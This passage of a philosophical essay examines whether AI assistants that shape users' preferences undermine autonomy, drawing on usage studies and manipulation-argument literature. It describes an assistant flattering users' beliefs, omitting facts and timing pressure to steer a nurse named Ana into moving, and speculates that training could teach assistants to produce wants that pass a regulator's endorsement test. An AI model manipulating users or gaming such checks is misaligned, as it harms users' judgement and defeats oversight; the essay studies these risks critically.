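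*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and sorted the conversations, checking for signs that they could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. A conversation counted as a severe risk to value judgements if the user systematically handed moral judgement over to the AI, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

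Severe risks were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), typically because the assistant emphatically agreed with what the user already believed. All three kinds of risk were more common in conversations about personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

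Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted and said "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case of a distorted value judgement. Such cases may be very rare, or they may go undetected because a person whose values have shifted has no reason to come back and complain. The study also has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it how many of these users would have believed the same things, or sent equally regrettable messages, on a friend's advice.

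The finding most relevant to Williams and Carroll's experiment is that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So some real users approve, at least at the time, of conversations that may be undermining their judgement, and a company that trained a model on these ratings could end up encouraging such conversations. The ratings do not show that this has happened. Moderate and severe risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

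People can approve of a conversation and still object to being influenced. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted 1,500 answers from PRISM, an earlier survey in which English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. About 18% of respondents opposed an AI that tries to influence its users, more than opposed any other trait, and only 12 people were in favour. Several wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human".

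Far more than 18% might object if someone asked them about influence, since the question did not mention it and most of the other 82% didn't bring it up. But the 18% includes people who complained only that AI is politically biased, which is a slightly different complaint. The answers still show that many people have preferences about how an AI may affect their preferences, and they can't express these with a thumbs-up button.

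### Dependence and lost skills

An assistant can also affect people's autonomy by making them want the assistant itself, or by leaving them less able to manage without it. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Heavy users show more signs of dependence, but this could be only because people who were already lonely or unwell use chatbots more.

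AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, have tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on them as mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, some find that companions reduce loneliness, and some find no effect on emotional dependence or social health.

The findings on skills are more concrete. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Neither result is about preferences, but both matter here because autonomy requires some competence, and a person who can no longer check advice has fewer ways of resisting it. Bengio and colleagues stress that there are hardly any long-term studies yet, and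 that it is difficult to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting loss of skill.

### Small effects and very large numbers

OpenAI said in its September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. A month later, PPC Land reported that Google's assistant had more than a billion monthly users (*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). With this many users, rare events happen constantly. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality. If 0.15% of OpenAI's weekly users were now emotionally attached to its products, 1.8 million people would be affected.

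A very small effect on each person can have considerable consequences for a society, because an election or a labour market responds to the total. If an assistant makes each user very slightly more interested in money, no single user has much reason to complain, however many others are affected. But a shift of one percentage point among 1.2 billion people changes the answers of 12 million.

Ordinary human influence happens on the same scale, but much of it cancels out because, for example, friends urge one person to take a better-paid job and another to stay near family. A few AI models advise many people, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment the products of three rival companies moved people in almost the same direction. That shift soon faded, but this is less reassuring if people consult an assistant before every important decision rather than once a year.

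AI may also influence people less in practice than in experiments, because people outside a study hear competing views, have more to lose by being wrong and may not want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with an AI. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. They point out that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. This is a good argument about propaganda, but it applies less to assistants because their users start the conversation.

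An effect could easily be large enough to matter to a society but too small for most existing studies to detect. An experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 51% in the share of people who give a particular answer to a question. The political experiments come close to that size, but they measured opinions, mostly on the day of the conversation. The trial that followed people's preferences for a month had 981 participants and no group without AI.

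## What makes a preference a person's own

A large enough trial could show that an assistant had changed what Ana wants, but not whether the new want is hers. Nothing stops her from acting on it, but that doesn't settle the question either. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, notes that hypnosis makes people want to do something rather than holding them back. A test of ownership therefore has to look at how a want relates to the rest of the person, or at how she came to have it. The four versions of Ana's story provide cases for both kinds of test.

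### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will, not just a desire to have it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions make someone a person. He calls animals and very young children wantons because they do not care which of their desires moves them.

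Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict fights it, and when he loses, he can sensibly say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict has no view about his craving. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt holds that even the willing addict lacks free will, because the craving would win even if he opposed it. But the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own by endorsing it.

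Ana wants to move and is glad that she wants to, so on this account the want is hers in all four versions. Frankfurt accepts results of this kind. He sets no limits on what people may base their second-order volitions on, and allows that they can form them capriciously. In a footnote he imagines that someone else deliberately got the willing addict addicted. Both of them may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning on the light. So even if the makers of Ana's assistant are fully to blame for steering her, she is not necessarily any less responsible for what she does.

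But whatever can set Ana's desires can also set her desires about them. In the upbringing case, the tutor gave her both her love of new places and the standards by which she approves of it. Appealing to third-order desires does not help, since the tutor could have shaped those as well. Frankfurt replies that a person can end this series by identifying decisively with a desire. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has no further question to settle, and his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. That may well be how people stop deliberating, but thorough steering would also remove a person's reservations, so more effective steering would make her meet Frankfurt's condition more clearly.

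It is also doubtful that higher-order desires deserve special authority. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes. Her upbringing has taught her to want only obedient desires, so she wishes this one would go away. If either desire is more her own, it seems to be the desire not to wash the dishes.

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory of autonomy, added a condition he called procedural independence. A person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and other people's influence must not have made that reflection alien to her. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that people can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy. A more basic difficulty is telling influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. Dworkin gave examples of subversive influences,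 such as hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence, but according to Colburn he admitted he had no general account. Open advice surely improves Ana's reflection, but it is disputed whether selective advice subverts it.

Researchers who want to build better recommender systems have also taken an interest in preferences about preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that some users welcome a change in their tastes. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before recommending something it predicts will change a user's tastes, much as film classification warns viewers in advance.

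Preferences about preferences, or higher-order preferences, are fairly stable. A new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could influence the higher-order preferences first, and then change the others with the user's approval. Checking a preference against someone's higher-order preferences is therefore a good test of whether it is their own when the influence has been brief or weak, but a poor one when it has gone on for years.

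### Reasoning that can respond to reasons

A person might endorse a desire and still be unable to respond to any reason against it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made responsiveness to reasons central to their theory of responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). As Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, people have the control responsibility requires when their act comes from their own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary practical reasoning. People can have this control even if they could not have done anything else.

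Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain moderate responsiveness with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If we keep the mechanism behind the purchase fixed and vary the circumstances, the buyer must recognise good reasons not to buy, in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who could see that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was, would not meet this condition. In at least one possible situation, the buyer must also recognise such a reason and act on it. One is enough because Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to every such reason.

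People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which they normally do in the course of growing up. They come to see that their choices affect the world, and they accept that others may fairly praise, blame or resent them for those choices. They must also base this view of themselves on evidence. (Fischer later said that he could give up the part about praise and blame.)

In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) discuss Mary, who firmly supports the right to abortion until a surgeon secretly gives her the opposite values. Her new values respond to reasons, since she would change her mind again if she saw good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza judge that her choices are still not her own, because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism behind them. She could do so later, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. It is hard to see why that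 should be enough, because Mary would be judging the operation by the values the surgeon gave her, and would probably think it had corrected a serious mistake.

In the selective advice case, Ana's reasoning works properly. If someone had told her about the rents or her hospital's plan to hire, she would have weighed them and might have stayed. She uses the same mechanism as in open advice, so this account gives no reason to treat the two wants differently, even though the assistant chose what to tell her in order to get a particular result.

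Todd and Tognazzini raise a related objection using a character, Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except one person's as a reason not to slap them. Because his reasoning is otherwise responsive, he counts as responsible for slapping that person, although he could not have seen the reason against it. One repair they consider is to require that people be able to recognise the reasons that actually apply. Ana would probably meet that requirement too, because she could understand the point about rents but has never heard it. Fischer and Ravizza could address her ignorance with a separate requirement that responsible people know enough about what they are doing. But she would be equally ignorant if she had never had an assistant and had not bothered to check the rents, so her ignorance alone does not capture what the steering adds.

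To judge the pressure case, we would need to know whether reasoning while tired and lonely is a different mechanism from ordinary reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart, and they rely on clear cases such as direct electronic interference with the brain. Ana also thought about the move for a month, presumably including some mornings when she was rested, so the night shifts cannot fully explain her preference.

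Upbringing is an easier case for them. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer accepts that people can be responsible even if someone designed them at the start of their lives, but denies it when the manipulation is direct and immediate. Ana's tutor may even have taught her to take responsibility.

All of this concerns responsibility, but a person may be responsible for acting on a preference that is not fully her own. Fischer himself has argued that when manipulated people seem not to be responsible, we are really noticing a loss of autonomy, which responsibility does not require (De Marco and Cyr 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*). If he is right, Ana's patients could fairly resent her for leaving in any of the four versions, but we would still need another account to decide whether the wish to leave was hers.

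### How the preference came about

Christman thinks that whether a preference is a person's own depends on its history. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) calls this a crucial advance on the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

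Suppose Ana reads a full record of the two years of selective advice and notices that the assistant mentioned the pay forty times and never mentioned the rents. She would probably be angry. If so, the want is not her own by Christman's test, even though she was glad of it the day before. In the pressure case she would have a further complaint, because tiredness inhibits reflection. She would have no objection to the record of open advice. Many people would agree with all three verdicts, but tests based on endorsement or responsiveness to reasons do not produce them.

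The verdicts depend on how Ana reacts to the record. Another nurse might read the same record and not mind, because she enjoys letting people talk her into things. Christman accepts this. He argues that, for any way of forming preferences, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form hers that way, and it would be wrong to say that she lacks autonomy just because her methods are unusual.

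In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the worry that accounts like his demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few of us could say how we acquired our tastes. If an AI assistant keeps logs, the test would be easier to apply to its influence than to a parent's.

The upbringing case is harder because Ana would judge the record by a standard the tutor gave her. If she read every lesson, she would approve, since she thinks people who love new places are lucky. Christman recognized this danger, and he objects to theories that require only that a person's desires fit together, because brainwashers could "coherently" manipulate an entire life. Robert Young had proposed that it is enough if people still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman replies that people who had been conditioned strongly enough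 would still identify with it.

Christman's own safeguard is the condition about self-reflection. If the tutor left Ana unable to question her love of new places, her approval of it does not count. But if she can question it skilfully, using other values the tutor gave her, she seems to meet the condition. To deny that she does, we would have to say what she ought to value or how children ought to learn. Christman does not want to rely on such objective standards, because they separate autonomy from the judgements people actually make.

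His test works best when the steering came late and changed only part of the person. An assistant that Ana started using two years ago has had little chance to shape the values she would use to judge its record. Her older values may not be better, but they give her a standard the assistant did not create. The longer an influence lasts and the more of a person it changes, the fewer independent values the person has left to judge it by.

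Alfred Mele's approach, a bypassing view, depends less on what Ana would approve of. On such views, according to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, the problem is that a person acquired her attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. Mele's character Sally, whose values psychologists replace while she sleeps, is a clear case. Open advice and selective advice both reach Ana through her own reasoning, so neither bypasses it. Pressure at the end of a night shift partly does, because she can still think then, but less well than usual. Someone has to decide how much fatigue is too much.

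A small child has few such capacities to bypass. In an example of Mele's, a goddess creates Ernie as a zygote, knowing that thirty years later he will do something that brings about an event she wants. De Marco and Cyr point out that, on bypassing views, there is no relevant difference between Ernie and an ordinary person in a deterministic world. A tutor who starts influencing Ana when she is three has almost as few capacities to bypass as the goddess had. So a bypassing view gives some reason to doubt that Ana's want is her own in the pressure case, but hardly any in the other three.

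### Other people

These accounts focus on a person's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have traditionally taken autonomy to connote independence, and so to reflect individualist assumptions. Many feminist philosophers have responded with relational accounts, in which social conditions also matter. One motive for these accounts, according to Baumann (2008), is that a theory of autonomy should not contradict the facts about our social existence.

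On weaker relational accounts, other people help cause autonomy by teaching us to reflect and telling us when we are fooling ourselves. On stronger accounts, certain relations are part of what autonomy is, so some philosophers would say that Tomas, the teacher with an AI guardian, lost his autonomy the day the guardian took over.

On the weaker form, the people missing from Ana's story matter. A colleague who had lived in the other city might have mentioned the rents, and if Ana had seen more of her friends, the assistant would have had fewer lonely weekends to exploit. Her upbringing also looks less worrying if the tutor was only one of her teachers. On the stronger form, we would want to know whether Ana can challenge or replace the assistant, and whether its makers serve her or the employer in the other city.

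The weaker form is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the other people help to cause. The stronger form has a more serious problem. Consider a woman who enters a strict convent after years of thought and with other good options, and who obeys her superior because she wants to. If her obedience is enough to make her preferences not her own, anyone who wants to overrule her for her own good has an excuse. The stronger form also can't distinguish between preferences held by the same person. Ana's social position is the same when we consider her wish to move as when we consider her liking for tea, so it can't show that only one of them is hers.

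### Sour grapes

A preference can be suspect even if no one has manipulated the person who holds it. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form or alter to fit the options they have, without noticing. If we count only the fox's present preferences, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes how people in bad conditions may similarly feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant.

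Suppose Ana's colleague Rosa also hoped to leave but had to stay to look after her father. A year later, she finds big cities noisy and the people in them cold. No one lied to Rosa or tried to persuade her when she was tired. She endorses her preference and can give reasons for it, but we may still doubt that it is good evidence of what she values.

Adjusting to limits is often sensible. Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which people knowingly cultivate tastes that they can satisfy. Rosa would be doing this if she told herself that she could not leave for some years and had better learn to enjoy where she lives. Colburn argues that Elster fails to explain the difference. Both processes have causes, so having causes does not distinguish them. Lack of awareness cannot be the whole problem, because hardly anyone consciously forms a preference for sleep. Higher-order desires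 shape lower ones in character planning, but they also do so when Friedman's obedient wife suppresses her dislike of washing up, so this is not enough to explain the difference.

Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences have a covert explanation, one that can explain the preference only while the person is unaware of it. Aesop's fox could not keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach. An explanation that the person simply hasn't noticed does not harm their autonomy.

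Colburn applies the same test to outside influence, using Roger Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People who learn about the advertisements may still want ice cream, but they must either find their own reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

Selective advice looks covert in this sense. Ana thinks she wants to move because it is the better choice, but once she learns that the assistant left things out on purpose, she can no longer trust how it described her options. She might check the rents and move anyway, but then her desire to move would have a different explanation. It is less clear whether pressure is covert, because a tired person can know why the assistant brings up the subject at night and still give in. Colburn claims that people need to be free of covert influence to decide for themselves,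 but leaves open whether they need anything more.

An AI system could produce adaptive preferences by controlling what is on offer, without persuading anyone. If a music app stops playing jazz to a listener, she may eventually decide that she never much cared for it, even though the app sent her no manipulative messages.

### The objection that everyone's preferences come from somewhere

A sceptic could reply that Rosa and the four Anas are no worse off than anybody else. We all get our preferences from parents, schools, friends and advertising, and nobody chose their first values. Either a preference that comes from outside can't be our own, in which case none of us has any, or it can, and the assistant seems to have done nothing unusual.

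Christman and most other philosophers who want to distinguish good histories of a preference from bad ones also start from the fact that no one is self-made. They can accept that every preference has outside causes but deny that all outside causes are alike. Beliefs have causes too, and we still trust a belief someone got by looking more than one they got from a blow to the head.

One reply to the sceptic is that some kinds of shaping build the capacity to choose. A young child cannot agree to her education, because she has too few values to base agreement on, but it can equip her to examine her values later. Peter Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes how parents treat small children partly as creatures to manage and partly as people to hold responsible, with the balance always shifting towards responsibility. "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances," he writes.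 *Autonomy and Orthonomy* similarly argues that people need substantive rational capabilities to govern themselves. On this view, it is a mistake to think education distorts a true self that existed before it.

Suppose Ana could have either of two tutors, and both would teach her to love new places. The first introduces her to people who have lived happily in one town all their lives and has her argue their side. The second praises every wish to travel and changes the subject when she asks about staying. At thirty, Ana might want the same job just as much whichever tutor she had, but only the first would have left her able to consider a reason for staying fairly. This difference distinguishes the tutors better than whether they meant to shape her, because good parents also mean to shape their children.

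The reply has two drawbacks. It makes ownership a matter of degree, since nobody can examine everything they learned as a child. It also favors some ways of life over others. A religious community that prizes obedience may regard lessons in doubt as a form of steering, with some justification, because children who learn to question everything are probably more likely to leave.

A good education also doesn't protect people from every later influence. Even if Ana's tutor taught her to argue both sides, the assistant can still give her selective advice, and she will then reason carefully about the facts it picked.

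## Whether being steered differs from being caused

Incompatibilists use the point that everyone's preferences come from somewhere to argue against free will, though the same point sounds like a defence of Ana's assistant. If a steered person is not free, and ordinary people in a deterministic world do not differ from her in any way that matters, then they are not free either. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, calls this manipulation argument the most powerful contemporary objection to compatibilism.

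De Marco and Cyr set it out roughly like this:

1. The victim of manipulation is neither free nor responsible for the act in question.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility separates the victim from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a compatibilist has to reject one of them. Whether they can depends on the case. For the argument to work, the manipulated person must meet every condition that compatibilists place on free action, such as endorsing the desire and being able to respond to reasons, and still seem to us not responsible.

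### Plum, Sally and Ernie

Derk Pereboom's well-known version has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He acts in character and approves of the desire that moves him, which is not irresistible. He sometimes restrains himself on moral grounds, and he would not have killed her if his reasons had been different.

In Case 1, as Pereboom describes it in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he decides to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done. In Case 2 the scientists program Plum only at the start of his life, making him reason selfishly much of the time so that he will commit the murder. In Case 3 his family and community, rather than scientists, train him to be just as selfish when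 he is too young to resist. In Case 4 he has a normal childhood in a deterministic world and turns out just as selfish.

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and finds no difference between any two neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in the later one. For instance, it can't matter whether the scientists act a minute before the murder or thirty years before. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

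In an earlier version of Case 1, the scientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, and critics objected that he was therefore not a real agent who could be held responsible. Pereboom responded by reducing the interference to a single intervention, which he compares to a bad smell or the news that the home team has lost. These can make people behave worse without their ceasing to be agents. In the revised case, the scientists calculate that the murder requires 15 units of selfishness and supply exactly that amount. If Plum had just heard about a large pay rise, the murder would have required 16 units, and he would not have killed White.

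This answers the critics but creates a problem for Pereboom. We normally blame a man who hits someone because his team lost, and the more the button resembles a lost match, the easier it is to blame Plum. Pereboom responds by stressing that the scientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder and then supplied them. But in a deterministic world, a lost match can guarantee a punch just as surely. The only difference is that somebody planned the murder, and by Case 4 Pereboom needs that difference to be irrelevant.

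Alfred Mele's cases, which De Marco and Cyr quote at length, involve a bigger change. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young, he had some reservations about torturing animals, and he freely set out to rid himself of those reservations. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her because she still has her memories. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders and that Sally is not responsible for hers, even though the two are now very similar. Likewise, if the psychologists gave Chuck Sally's old values, many people would think he deserved no credit for his good deeds the next day.

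Mele's other case is Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote. She could plan his act thirty years ahead because she knew the exact state of the universe and its laws. De Marco and Cyr call this original design, and they call Sally's case and Plum's first case mid-life manipulation. Mele does not use Ernie to argue that compatibilism is false. Cyr notes in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016) that Mele is agnostic about compatibilism.

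Of the four versions of Ana's story, pressure is the closest to mid-life manipulation. The assistant reaches her as an adult with values of her own, and works on her mood much as the button works on Plum's. This differs greatly from Sally's case because Ana keeps her values. Upbringing resembles original design, and is most like Plum's third case, except that Plum's community wanted a particular kind of man, while Ana's tutor had no particular job in mind. Selective advice has no real counterpart, because philosophers who discuss these cases usually assume that victims know enough about what they are doing, and Ana does not know about the rents.

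### Accepting that the victim is free

A hard-line reply rejects the first premise, that a manipulated person is not responsible. Harry Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and holds that this person is responsible for what they do as a result. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway, and that it doesn't matter whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's designs. His theory all but commits him to this view, because it bases responsibility only on the present structure of a person's desires.

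McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, takes a more cautious hard line by considering Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum is as complex as any of us. He can feel remorse or pride, he resents people who wrong him, and he grew up in the normal way. Someone with an open mind about determinism would not be sure that he lacks responsibility. Assuming that he does means assuming that compatibilism is false, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. If neighbouring cases are alike, we should be equally unsure about Case 3, and so on back to the button in Case 1. McKenna claims to have shown only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1, not that he is responsible.

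Pereboom and McKenna thus agree that all four cases should get the same verdict, but Pereboom argues from Case 1 to Case 4 and McKenna argues in the opposite direction. Pereboom has one advantage, because he starts from a firm verdict, while McKenna has only doubt about Case 4 to start from. A reader who is certain about Case 1 and undecided about Case 4 should probably side with Pereboom. But few readers will be certain about the revised Case 1, and some philosophers suspect that what certainty we have comes from anger at the scientists. Pereboom concedes that his argument can't compel anyone, and that a compatibilist with the opposite intuitions is not being irrational.

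Sofia Jeppsson, whose hard-line reply Moore discusses, thinks our verdicts about responsibility depend on whose point of view we take. The holographic doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* does what his program makes him do, but viewers follow him as he weighs his options and don't find it odd to hold him responsible. A full story about Plum would likewise shift our attention to his reasons and away from the button, which stands out in a brief description.

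Moore replies with a thought experiment in which a scientist first moves Plum's arm, making him shoot White without wanting to. Everybody agrees that Plum is not responsible for that. The scientist then intervenes one step further back in the chain of causes each time, until reaching Plum's brain, and Moore thinks Plum should not be held responsible in any of these cases. A hard-liner can answer that Plum's deliberation contributes nothing to the shooting when the scientist moves only his arm, but starts to contribute at some point as the interventions move further back.

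Real cases don't settle the matter. Hard-liners point to new parents and religious converts, who sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, and whom we still treat as responsible. Gary Watson's example of Robert Harris, who murdered two boys, counts against their view. The murders sickened newspaper readers, but Watson observed that people become ambivalent about blaming Harris when they learn that he had lived through years of abuse and institutions. Harris could apparently still reason and choose, so his case is uncomfortably close to Plum's third case.

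If the hard line is right, Ana is responsible for leaving in both the pressure and the upbringing cases. This would undercut one common objection to manipulative AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. A hard-liner would need a different objection, and there are many, such as that the assistant's makers treated Ana as a means of collecting a fee. Holding Ana responsible does not excuse anyone else.

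Some philosophers think that victims of manipulation are responsible, but less so, or for fewer things. On one such view, described by De Marco and Cyr, Plum deserves less blame in Case 1 because the button makes it harder for him to do the right thing. This fits the pressure case, since Ana had to resist the idea of moving when she was least able to. Others argue that the manipulator has lost the right to blame the victim. Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs the whole world, including Ernie's murder of Jones, and then blames Ernie for it. Todd takes the absurdity of this as evidence that Ernie is not to blame at all, but a hard-liner can say that Ernie is to blame and that God is in no position to blame him. Similarly, an employer who paid for the pressure could hardly blame Ana for deserting her patients, even if her old colleagues could.

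### Looking for a difference

A soft-line reply accepts that the victim is not responsible and rejects the second premise. Sripada notes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that most people on both sides share the intuition that brainwashing makes its victims unfree, but disagree about the source of that intuition. Incompatibilists think it comes from noticing that the victim lacks ultimate control, while many compatibilists think it comes from noticing damage to the victim's capacities, which determinism alone would not cause.

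Bypassing views are soft-line replies of this second kind, and they handle Sally's case well. Other soft-liners argue that the manipulator makes the difference. One such view is that the scientists, rather than Plum, are the causal source of the murder, meaning the cause that stays most tightly linked to it when other circumstances change. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, proposes instead that manipulation takes away "social autonomy", a kind of freedom that determinism leaves intact and whose loss also explains what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination.

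Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that Plum does not act intentionally in Case 1. An act is intentional only if an intention causes it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire makes him let go, but he does not let go intentionally. The causation also goes wrong when somebody else's decision comes between intention and movement, as when a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions and chooses to trigger the matching movements. Buckareff thinks the scientists in Case 1 interfere in the same way. The comparison seems strained for the revised case, though, because they press the button before Plum starts to deliberate and do not interfere after that.

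The main worry about soft-line replies is that incompatibilists can rewrite the case to meet each new condition. In one of Moore's examples, the soft-liner objects that Plum's selfishness in Case 1 has no long history, and Case 2 gives it one. In another, the objection is that the scientists single Plum out while determinism applies to everyone, so we can imagine billions of manipulators with one victim each. McKenna thinks a soft-liner could stop this only by showing that nobody could ever artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and he sees no convincing way to show that. He therefore advises compatibilists to repair the incompatibilist's case themselves and then take the hard line.

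However, a rewritten case helps incompatibilists only if the victim still seems unfree in it. Stephen Kearns poses a dilemma for them, which De Marco and Cyr summarise. If the manipulation itself removes the victim's responsibility, then the victim differs in a relevant way from ordinary people, who have not been manipulated. If it doesn't, the manipulation is not essential to the argument, and it should be possible to describe people who seem unfree simply because of determinism. Kearns offers examples of determined people who do not seem unfree. Each revision that makes Plum more like the rest of us also weakens the reaction that the argument relies on. Sally seems clearly not responsible, but opinions about Ernie are much less settled.

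Many philosophers therefore take a soft line on some cases and a hard line on others. Fischer, for instance, takes a soft line on Case 1 and a hard line on Case 2. This mixed position is more plausible than taking the same line on every case. On this view, Ana is responsible in the upbringing case, and her responsibility in the pressure case depends on how badly the assistant's timing impaired her thinking.

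Suppose a regulator adopts a soft-line condition as a rule, and allows an assistant to influence people only if they endorse their new wants on reflection. A company could then train its assistant to produce wants that pass this test. Reinforcement learning would favor influence that passes and still earns the reward, much as an incompatibilist rewrites a case until it satisfies the condition and still seems troubling. A system that learned to do this would be influencing real people, not just challenging a compatibilist's argument.

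### Whether it matters that somebody did it

Natalie is as sweet as Sally was. While she sleeps, a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If Natalie is not responsible either, then neither anger at a manipulator nor her being someone's tool can explain our verdict, because there is no manipulator in her story. She and Sally both lost overnight the values they had lived by, and neither took part in the change.

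We can't run the same test on Ernie, because taking Diana out of his story leaves an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and whether that man is responsible is the question in dispute. Our judgment that Ernie is unfree therefore seems to depend mostly on Diana's plan. Kadri Vihvelin also offers a dilemma about this. We may think Ernie is unfree because he is Diana's tool. If that is a good reason, he differs from everyone else in a relevant way, and the second premise is false. Otherwise, our reaction to him isn't evidence of anything.

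So a manipulator may be irrelevant when the change is large and comes late, but may still matter a good deal to how we see someone who was shaped from the start. This matters for AI because its steering can begin as a side effect, a learned strategy or an operator's aim. A side effect is like the storm, while an operator's aim is like the scientists' plan, even though a machine carries it out. Buckareff argues that a device programmed to carry out its designer's intentions interferes by proxy, just as the designer would. A learned strategy is harder to classify because nobody at the company wanted Ana to move, but the assistant, unlike a storm, reliably did whatever made moving more attractive to her.

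If Natalie and Sally deserve the same verdict, then for drastic changes in adults we don't need to decide whether the assistant counts as a manipulator. We can look at what happened to Ana's values and thinking. This is convenient because she could learn something about those changes by comparing her old messages with her present opinions, but she cannot inspect the company's intentions. The manipulator is harder to ignore when an AI tutors children. Two children might receive exactly the same lessons, one from a tutor built to produce loyal customers and the other from a tutor that came to teach that way by accident. On a manipulator-focused view, only the first child may be less responsible when she grows up, even though the two women could be identical.

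### Adding chance

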